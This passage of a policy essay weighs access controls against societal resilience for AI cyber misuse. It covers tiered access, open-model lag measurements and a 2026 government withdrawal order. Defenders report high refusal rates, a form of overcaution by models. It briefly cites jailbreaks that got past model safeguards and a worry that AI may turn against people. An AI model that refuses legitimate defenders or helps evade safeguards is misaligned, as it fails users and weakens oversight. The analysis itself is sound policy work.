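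Monitoring also reduces privacy. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic will keep business customers' data for 30 days with models at this level, to better handle malicious activity. Greenblatt accepts the loss of privacy and thinks companies should tell people that requests to powerful models aren't private.

### OpenAI's tiers for hacking skills

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) sets out two tiers of access for approved defenders, above the ordinary service. Daybreak Blue gives them the company's general models with safeguards adapted to defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for security research, including writing exploits to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use, restricts what they may do and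 requires legal attestations. From September 2026, individual members also had to use hardware security keys, physical devices that make it harder for a thief to take over an account.

OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as getting round a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol, its main model at the time, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% for Red users. Blue access made little difference because it removes the filters around the model but not the refusals trained into it. The test did not assess how well OpenAI chooses its customers.

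GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. At launch, users could have it check code for security but not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the strongest functions were reserved for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI can also make Astra refuse a broader range of requests from people it has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

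Since 5 November 2026 the top tier has had GPT-6 Cyber, its own version of Astra. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that selected Red customers got it first and that OpenAI planned to extend it to all approved Red customers over the following weeks. Even approved customers face limits on requests that could severely harm essential services. OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do, and by default accepts automated requests only from approved networks.

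The gap between the tiers remains wide. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks on a test of remote exploits, while Astra under Daybreak Blue refused all of them. A defender who needs to prove that a flaw is dangerous therefore gets little help from Daybreak Blue.

### When attackers and defenders ask the same question

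Anderljung and Hazell give the example of someone who asks for the most effective ways to hack a particular network. The person may be a criminal or a professional whom the network's owner has hired to test it. A better classifier could not tell them apart, because the difference is whether the owner agreed, and the request doesn't include that fact.

Anthropic's classifiers treat such requests as suspect, which is safe but hinders honest testers. OpenAI asks testers to prove their identity. This helps more, but an approved user may be dishonest or may lose control of an account, so OpenAI also needs the hardware keys and the monitoring. Neither solution suits phishing, because too many people write marketing emails for a company to vet them all, and a filter would be close to the break-even case in the table.

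Access control is more likely to work when dangerous outputs can be recognized and few people have a legitimate reason to want them. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that a company offering a drug-discovery model as a service could block any compound above a certain toxicity and set up an approval process for researchers who work on countermeasures. Most customers would never notice the restriction. In software, by contrast, many people look for flaws as part of their ordinary work.

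### Defenders who don't get through the checks

A large bank has lawyers and a security team to handle an application for access, while a town's water utility may have neither. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that even many established defenders have run into high refusal rates across the leading models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that some security researchers feel the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

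In response, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. That should help those who are put off by the price or lack the skills, but it doesn't help a researcher whom OpenAI won't approve for the tier they need.

Small organisations can also benefit without having access themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how Poland's CERT Polska used the company's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers. MikroTik then released fixes for everyone who uses the routers. This helps organisations that use common products and install the fixes, but not a hospital running a program that no one else uses.

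### Models that anyone can download

All these controls depend on the model staying on the developer's computers. Shevlane discusses ways to protect a copy that users hold themselves, such as encrypting the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key, or adding weights that make it fail if anyone alters it. But he calls structured access for such copies "an uphill struggle", and the developer cannot monitor how people use them.

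Some dangerous models are also easy to build from scratch. In 2021 two researchers made a drug-discovery model produce toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours it listed more than 40,000, some predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. The researchers had built the model from public data and software and ran it on a 2015 MacBook, so no company's identity checks would have stopped them. Anderljung and Hazell reply that it is still worth reducing the number of people who can do such things. Their argument is reasonable when building a model takes rare skill, but much weaker when anyone can download one.

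Greenblatt says his proposal does not address misuse of open models. He thinks developers would have to withhold the weights of any model that makes biological weapons substantially easier to build, at least until defences are strong enough or other steps in making a weapon are hard enough. His proposal therefore needs containment to keep such weights private, and structural measures to make publishing them safe.

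## The case for changing the conditions around AI use

Access control depends on a person or classifier judging whether a request is harmful. Supporters of structural measures doubt that this is usually possible. Narayanan and Kapoor argued this in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They say that whether an output does harm depends on where and how somebody uses it, and that the model rarely has that information. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where the harm would occur.

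### What a model cannot know

A phishing email may say only that a deadline is close and that the recipient should open an attachment. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the criminal has no reason to show the model. Narayanan and Kapoor's longer 2025 essay, also called "AI as Normal Technology" and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, applies the point to a whole attack. The attacker's own program sends the model one small task at a time, such as scanning social media profiles or drafting a message, and only that program contains the plan. They say that none of the tasks is malicious in itself. That is true of scanning profiles, but hardly of the last step they list, exploiting accounts with stolen passwords.

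Propagandists can likewise ask a model for an accurate summary of real news stories and add the misleading context themselves, so a model that refused to write anything false would still be useful to them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

A developer could give the model more context, such as the user's search history. According to the 2025 essay, this violates least privilege, the security principle that each part of a system should get only the access it needs. Anyone who hijacked the model could then steal the data.

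Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so models should refuse to make them. Narayanan and Kapoor first put intimate images made without consent in the same class, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model has no information about who has consented. They still think it worthwhile for a model to refuse all nude images, because users lose much less from that than from a refusal to write emails. So a safeguard inside the model can make sense even when the model lacks context, if the legitimate requests it blocks have little value.

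The argument is also weaker against monitoring than against refusals. An investigator can review hundreds of requests from one account and compare them with a later attack. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far easier than building safety into the model and see it as a possible advantage of closed models.

### Resilience and the single chokepoint

The 2025 essay draws on Marchant and Stevens, who distinguish four ways to govern a new technology: risk analysis and precaution, which come before any harm, and liability and resilience, which come after it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that regulators cannot judge AI's risks well enough in advance to rely on the first two, and that liability works poorly when it is unclear what caused a harm. They use "resilience" to mean preparing beforehand to reduce the damage from a shock, such as a sudden improvement in AI hacking or the theft of a model's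 weights.

Advocates of changing the conditions around AI use mostly propose policies that would be worth having even if their view of AI is wrong, such as protecting the free press, bringing more technical expertise into government, building early-warning systems and requiring companies to report incidents.

In their 2026 reply to Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on one chokepoint, whereas resilience distributes defences across society. If somebody leaks the weights of a restricted model, the restriction fails everywhere at once. Keeping AI in a few hands also makes many products depend on the same model and share its flaws. The 2025 essay compares this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

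Suppose an attack must get past three independent defences, each of which stops 70% of attempts. Only 2.7% would get through all three. A single barrier that stopped 97.3% would do equally well, but if it failed, every attempt would succeed, whereas if one of the three defences failed, only 9% would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends this kind of layering and compares it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing together against an infection.

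The calculation assumes that the defences fail independently, but an intruder who steals an administrator's password may be able to turn off the mail filter, the logs and the backups together. The calculation also describes several defences around one target, whereas much of what Narayanan and Kapoor call distribution involves many targets, each with its own defences. One hospital's good backups don't protect a hospital in the next town. Spreading responsibility across thousands of organisations means that one failure won't expose them all, but it also makes it very likely that some will be badly defended.

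### Adaptation, with an election as the example

In the earlier formula, adaptation as Bernardi and colleagues describe it leaves the share of people who have a capability unchanged and reduces the attempts, the chance of success or the damage. They compare restrictions on AI to cuts in carbon emissions, and adaptation to preparing for the climate change that still happens. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plainer account of the same ideas, adds the example of cars. Although the number of vehicles kept growing, road deaths began to fall around 1970, partly because of seat belts, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving.

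Their framework follows an AI capability through five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Restrictions act on the first two, and adaptation acts on the other three. In their election example, the use is making fake recordings of a politician, perhaps tailored to individual voters. The initial harm is that voters believe something false, for instance about a candidate or where to vote. The impact is an election result that doesn't reflect what voters wanted, or a loss of trust in elections.

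Measures to *avoid* the misuse make it harder or less worthwhile to attempt. Governments can make election interference a crime, within the limits of free speech. Social media platforms can ask new users to prove they are human. This check hinders networks of automated accounts but doesn't stop a real person from posting a fake, and a criminal law may not deter a propagandist who lives abroad.

Measures to *defend* are meant to stop voters from believing fakes that somebody has already made. Platforms can use detection tools to find AI-generated content and then label or remove it, or let users attach corrections. Cameras and editing software can record a picture's history, which helps a newspaper show that the picture is genuine. Neither detection tools nor these records would catch a real photograph with a false caption, but a user's correction could. Public campaigns can teach people to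 question what they see. However, a campaign that taught voters to distrust every recording would increase the "liar's dividend" mentioned by Bernardi and colleagues, the benefit a public figure gets from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake.

Measures to *remedy* the harm limit the damage after the fakes have misled people. An impartial investigation can restore some trust, and in extreme cases a government can rerun the vote, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done. But a rerun can come after the winners have governed for years. Berlin's partial rerun of the 2021 federal election took place in 2024. Investigators would also need strong evidence that the fakes had affected the result, which is hard to get when nobody knows why people voted as they did.

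Bernardi and colleagues offer the example as an aid to brainstorming and make no claim about how likely this threat is or how well the measures would work. To choose among the options, they propose a cycle of three steps: identify and assess the risks, find and evaluate possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure their effects. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep repeating this cycle.

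Before an election, the first step would be to find out how well current models can imitate a candidate and who is already using them this way. Developers' tests, usage statistics and incident reports could help. Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to lead such tests, because a developer that built the best possible propaganda bot would have to admit that its model could be used to make one and that it had no way to prevent this.

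In the second step, researchers might compare account checks with warning labels on cost, effect and the burden on ordinary users. In the third, platforms would adopt the better measure and check afterwards whether fewer people had believed the fakes. Lessons from one election may be out of date by the next, because a country may hold a national election only every four or five years, while AI companies release new models every few months.

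It is also hard to tell whether a society has become more resilient overall. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure this, but treats the underlying capacities as not directly observable. It also notes a tension between coping, which preserves the existing system, and adaptation, which may require changing it. Rerunning a corrupted election, for example, is a way of coping that doesn't make the next election any safer.

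### Three places where conditions can change

People can change the conditions of AI use at the company that provides the model, at the organisation that runs a system built on it, or in the wider world. This choice matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights.

| Place | Measure | Election example | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Logging and rate limits | Record who generated a candidate's voice | Lost on private hardware, possible at a hosting company |
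| Provider | Defaults | Tag every generated video as made by AI | Users can remove the tag |
| Organisation | Permissions | Require two people to approve posts from the election office's account | Still works |
| Organisation | Isolation | Keep the voter register off the network used for email | Still works |
| World | Checks where the harm would occur | Verify genuine footage and new accounts | Still works, but may face more attempts |

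The provider's measures are the least durable because they don't apply to private copies. But many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, and Narayanan and Kapoor would require every host, of open or closed models, to monitor and report misuse. This would catch misuse by people who lack the hardware or patience to run a model themselves.

An organisation that runs an AI system decides what the system can reach. For example, a bank might let its customer-service assistant read the terms of an account but not move money, and keep it on a separate network from the payment system. A fraudster who tricks the assistant then gains little, whichever model the bank uses. The bank also has context that the developer lacks, such as whether it hired the person testing its network. Narayanan and Kapoor generally want control to sit with the organisations and people who use AI, whereas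 nonproliferation puts it with governments and developers. But the bank's permissions protect only its own systems, and don't stop a criminal from using another copy of the same model against somebody else.

Measures outside the AI model apply no matter how an attacker prepared. A software company can repair a flaw, a DNA supplier can screen its orders, and a bank can delay the first payment to a new recipient. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) recommends such measures for dangers that rules about models may miss, such as when someone combines a model with sensitive biological data. It cites the US AI Action Plan, which requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. That requirement leaves a gap because it doesn't cover buyers without federal funding.

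Open weights can still strain these measures. A filter that misses one fake in 1,000 will let through ten times as many if propagandists produce ten times as many. Measures that verify genuine material are less affected. A propagandist with a private copy of a video model can leave off the tag that marks a fake, but that doesn't change the record attached to a broadcaster's real footage.

### Objections and concessions

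Critics can point out that adaptation is slow. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes Anthropic's use of Mythos Preview to search open-source software for flaws. By 22 May 2026, the company had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or about 14%. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic had announced the model only in early April, so the count probably understates how many flaws maintainers will eventually fix. But the median time to fully fix a flaw on the US government's list of those known to be under attack has also risen, from 32 to 43 days, while attackers exploit new flaws less than a day after disclosure, on average.

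Aspen Digital wants the government to put helping defenders ahead of restricting models. Defenders don't need to fix everything at the same speed, and a US directive now requires federal agencies to prioritize flaws that are exposed, already under attack, easy to exploit automatically or especially damaging. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that they no longer think powerful hacking tools can be kept from malicious people. If the agencies are right, the fact that adaptation is slow is a reason to start early. It is also a reason to value any delay that a restriction provides, which is Toner's argument for an adaptation buffer.

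Adaptation also requires many more people to act than restriction does. One company can withhold a model, but thousands of organisations have to install patches and train staff, and many have little money for this. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls on Congress to fund work by open-source developers, smaller businesses and local utilities. According to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), at least one in five cyber incidents in 2025 targeted a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. Only about a quarter of those attacks exploited a software flaw, so these companies need more than faster patching.

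Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their 2024 essay that downstream defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society", and in their 2026 essay that governments have so far done little to build resilience, partly because so many bodies have to cooperate. Their best reply is that spending on these defences also protects against threats that don't involve AI.

Some harms, such as deaths, cannot be remedied the way a bank can refund stolen money. For a pathogen that spreads, nearly all the protection has to come from avoidance and defence, and a single failure could be catastrophic. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI may create problems faster than society can respond, and that some could do permanent damage if left unchecked even briefly. They don't regard adaptation as failsafe or as an excuse for developers to take risks, and they still consider restrictions on capabilities crucially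 important. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think that nonproliferation, with limited exceptions, makes the risks of AI worse in the long run because it weakens resilience. Evidence that adaptation is slow therefore damages their position more than that of Bernardi and colleagues, who want both adaptation and restrictions.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the 2025 essay, presents rapid progress as a reason not to rely on ordinary defences. The group expects AI to begin a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into the Israeli intelligence service Mossad and everybody else. A good password is enough against everybody else, but nothing helps against Mossad. The group argues that phishing filters and similar defences will likewise fail against far more capable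 AI, although it values early controls because they gain time. It is mainly concerned with AI systems that turn against people on their own, which is not misuse, but the argument would apply to misuse if a criminal could obtain and direct such a system.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders will have powerful AI too, along with better access to the systems they protect. They point out that automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human can match, and that defenders benefited even though anyone could download the tools. They admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Their reply is convincing if defenders can act on what AI finds, but the backlog of unrepaired flaws suggests that many can't yet.

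Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to encourage competition, including through open-weight models, and to make AI widely available for defence. They concede that these policies might make a superintelligent system harder to control, if one were ever built, so they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. A government could do so by ending a subsidy or rewriting a rule, but it couldn't recall weights that a company had already published.

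## How long a restriction keeps a capability scarce

Hendrycks and colleagues present nonproliferation as a way to gain time, and most of its critics agree that time would be useful. They disagree about how much time a restriction can provide and what governments should do to get it.

### A moving frontier and a fixed capability

Toner (2025) distinguishes two targets for AI policy. A frontier target is whatever the best models can do at the moment. A fixed-capability target is one particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the American power grid, and it stays the same while models improve. The best model costs more to train each year, so a government that cares about the frontier can concentrate on the few companies with enormous data centres. But once one company has built a model with a given ability, the cost of reproducing that ability falls quickly. Toner says that what once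 needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years.

Misuse mostly requires a fixed level of capability, because a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could track large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective every year, and Toner expects the same of any lasting attempt to keep dangerous AI out of circulation.

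The distinction also explains why she thinks export controls on chips could limit how many developers can train a leading model, even though they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

Some people reply that the frontier is what matters for misuse too, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with an older one. Toner thinks this will work in some cases. But somebody has to build the newer model into defensive tools and install them.

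### The adaptation buffer

During Toner's adaptation buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For hacking, she suggests training the operators of essential services, building the best models into common security software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, her list includes screening DNA orders, developing vaccines that work against many pathogens, and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as sketches, since she isn't an expert in either field.

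The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a capability and ends when the capability is widely available. Limited restrictions can lengthen it by delaying the end, for instance if companies keep new frontier models private for months or years before anyone publishes an equivalent. Better forecasting can lengthen it by making the start earlier. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Toner treated this report as the start of the buffer for that capability, though no model clearly had it yet. Unlike restrictions, forecasting doesn't deny anyone a model, but it helps only if someone acts on it.

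She acknowledges that the strategy might fail. Several new threats could arrive within a few years, or overhauling the security of essential services might prove too hard. Someone could also discover a technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release. She limits the argument to misuse because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of controlling machines more capable than themselves.

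Toner finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own view. She counts Hendrycks and colleagues among those who want to restrict access indefinitely. But they write that nonproliferation is not a permanent defence, so the disagreement is probably smaller than her essay's title suggests.

### How far open models trail closed ones

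Researchers usually measure the buffer by giving an open-weight model the same tests as a series of closed models, finding the closed model with a similar score and counting the months between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with an index that combines many tests of general ability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. It had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

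General ability is only a rough guide to misuse, so a lag measured on hacking tasks is more useful here. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measures this lag for two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

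AISI also tested the models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker has to complete a long series of steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older. AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It concludes that open models trail closed models by four to seven months on hacking, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

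Other groups have made similar estimates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes one by Lyptus Research, which used 291 hacking tasks and measured their difficulty by how long human experts take to complete them. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* gives two figures from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers the newest model in these comparisons, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in August 2026. It assesses the model with a version of Epoch AI's index limited to cybersecurity.

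| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May and July 2026 | General ability | About 8 months (V4-Pro) and 6 months (GLM-5.2) |
| Lyptus Research, April 2026 | Hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months (GLM-5.2) and 5 months (V4-Pro) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | Nearly 7 months (GLM-5.2) and over 7 months (V4-Pro) |
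| Barry | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months (GLM-5.3) |

Differences of a month or two in this table mean little. CAISI and AISI both compare GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6, but one gives a lag of about six months and the other four, apparently because they count from different dates. The choice of tests matters more. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones that developers cannot train for, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for Epoch AI's estimate of four months, the true lag would be nearly eight. The same analysis cautions that tests may also overstate the gap, because the outside companies that host open models for these tests may run them badly.

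A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. Lyptus found that the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. A lag of 5.7 months therefore means open models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

AISI's cost figures support Toner's claim that a fixed capability gets cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated an average cost of $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro, which was released five months later. These are the costs of running a model, and Toner's argument is about the cost of training one, but an attacker who downloads a finished model pays only to run it.

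### Claude Mythos Preview after eight months

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If AISI's figure of a four-to-seven-month lag held, an open-weight model would match it between 7 August and 7 November.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished three of its ten runs on The Last Ones and completed 22 steps on average. Kimi K3 appears to have the best published result for an open-weight model on this range. Its developer, Moonshot, had promised to publish the weights by 27 July. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it finished one run in ten and averaged 17 steps, which is much closer to Opus 4.6's average of 16 than to Mythos Preview's. Kimi K3 also failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 tests on flaws in Chrome's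 JavaScript engine, whereas the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks later. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview can, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits when people think open ones are dangerous. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, but that doesn't mean it matches Mythos Preview. Counting Barry's six-to-seven-month gap back from August would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared.

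So an open-weight model could do something similar after about four months, but by early December none had clearly matched Mythos Preview's score on the same range. Other tests suggest that the gap is small. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED report from November, describes simulated break-ins run by the testing company Vals. A restricted OpenAI model met 81% of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model met 73%. The OpenAI model cost $17 to $46 an attempt, and the DeepSeek model cost $2 to $3.

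Some of Mythos Preview's capabilities were never scarce. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that the security company AISLE gave eight other models a piece of code with a flaw that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. All eight found the flaw, including a small open model that costs $0.11 per million tokens. But AISLE had already picked out the relevant code, which is a large part of the work of finding a flaw. One model that did well on this test then labeled another faulty program safe.

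Four months is nearly three times the 43 days that organisations typically take to fix a flaw already under attack. That is enough time to deal with a known flaw if a fix is available and the owner is attentive. It may not be enough for the flaws that AI finds in large numbers. At the pace of the first 45 days, maintainers of open-source software would need about ten and a half months to fix the estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported by then. That is longer than any lag in the table. The pace may have improved since, but users also have to install each fix.

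Publishing a fix can help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to study repairs that Mozilla had published for Firefox but had not yet sent to users. For $1,000 of computing, the model worked out what each repair was for and built an attack that could steal passwords from anyone who opened a web page. This worked against six recent releases. Once a model like GLM-5.3 is public, defenders lose some of the time they used to have between writing a fix and installing it.

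Meanwhile, closed models have continued to improve. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor broke into a much better defended simulated network in every completed run, though AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and no staff were defending the network. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, so if open models lag by four to seven months, an open equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027. Many defenders will still be working through the flaws that Mythos Preview found by then.

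### Why the lag could grow

These lags depend on companies choosing to publish their weights, and most of the leading open-weight models come from China. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that several Chinese developers have become more cautious. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their latest models before release. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model, although Qwen is among the world's most downloaded families of open models.

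They were responding to China's Ministry of Commerce, which in October proposed to ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks or threaten military targets. The draft could also limit the use of "world-leading" language models abroad. There may be other motives too. One analyst told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly views hacking ability as a strategic asset. A government with that view may restrict exports while continuing to build such tools for itself.

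It is too early to say how far China will restrict exports of model weights. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* noted in July that officials were reportedly discussing limits at about the time President Xi reaffirmed the country's support for open-source AI. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is only showing that it could cut off the supply. American companies may keep publishing open-weight models whatever China does. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions a July letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

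Because attackers need only one good open model, the lag depends on the fastest developer that still publishes. Suppose five developers would match a closed model after 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12 months. If the first three stopped publishing, the lag would double from four months to eight. If any one of them started again, the lag would fall back to six months or less. Ding and Anderson don't list DeepSeek among the companies that have held back, even though the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

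Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving offensive hacking material out of training is a good but imperfect compromise between cost and effectiveness. Neither this approach nor an export ban affects GLM-5.3, which people have already downloaded.

### Export controls after publication

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights. He argues that export controls can still reduce the danger, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

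American controls on models have so far targeted closed ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that a January 2025 rule covered the weights of some closed models but exempted published weights. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* in June 2026 that the Trump administration was not enforcing that rule. The order that month against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also concerned closed models.

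A file that anyone can copy is a poor point of control, but many people who use open models depend on rented hardware or a hosting company. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that policymakers overrate controls on chips and underrate the systems that connect AI to the world, such as cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning export controls that don't work, but agrees that the companies providing access to models are often in the best position to act.

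A government could require these companies to check foreign customers and refuse suspicious ones. That would hinder attackers who have no hardware of their own and no host in a more permissive country, but not a state or a rich criminal group with its own servers. It would also matter less as the same abilities came to run on cheaper machines. If Toner is right about how fast that happens, controls on hosting might extend the buffer against poorly equipped attackers by a year or two.

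### What the time is worth

Withholding a model's weights has recently kept its hacking abilities scarce for about four to eight months. AISI warns against applying its figures to other abilities, so they don't show how long a restriction would keep biological abilities scarce.

Invented figures can show how much the value of such a delay depends on preparation. Suppose a new capability would cause 100 units of harm a year against present defences and 50 against better ones, which take six months to put in place. Suppose a restriction also keeps the capability from every attacker for six months. Some attackers might drop their plans, while others might attack later.

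| Total harm over five years (all figures invented) | Attackers drop their plans | Attackers wait |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction, no preparation | 500 | 500 |
| Restriction, no preparation | 450 | 500 |
| Preparation, no restriction | 275 | 275 |
| Restriction and preparation | 225 | 250 |

If nobody prepares, the restriction prevents at most six months of harm, and none if attackers wait for it to end. Preparation does far more good in this example, and it also makes the restriction useful against patient attackers, who then face better defences. But the defences have to be ready before the restriction ends. If they took two years, patient attackers could strike in the seventh month, and the restriction would again prevent no harm.

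Some defenders used the time after Mythos Preview to find software flaws. Fasano and colleagues say that Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 in critical software. A post reproduced by Mediafax summarises a study of 13 large American companies with early access. The study found that their disclosures of flaws rose by about 120% relative to those of Chinese technology companies, but by only about 40% relative to those of other large companies outside China. Disclosing a flaw doesn't fix it, and these companies were among those best able to defend themselves. Eight months might still give a water utility time to disconnect its control systems from the internet, even if it couldn't replace them.

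## What happened when models and users were cut off

A restriction gains useful time only if it keeps attackers away from the capability in the meantime. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all customers. Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described operations whose accounts the company had banned between December 2025 and August 2026. The order and the bans give some evidence of what people do when they lose access, though much of it comes from Anthropic alone.

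### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which its own researchers had got past some of the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

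Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, and was given no further details. According to Fortune (2026), the government demanded that Anthropic either fix the jailbreak or remove the models. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

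The order was an export control, issued as an "is-informed letter", that required Anthropic to get a licence before it exported either model or gave any foreign person access (Mayer Brown law firm briefing, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). American law treats giving a technology to a noncitizen as an export even if that person is in the United States (Kahn, *‘Fix this code’*, 2026), so Anthropic's own foreign employees could no longer use or work on the models.

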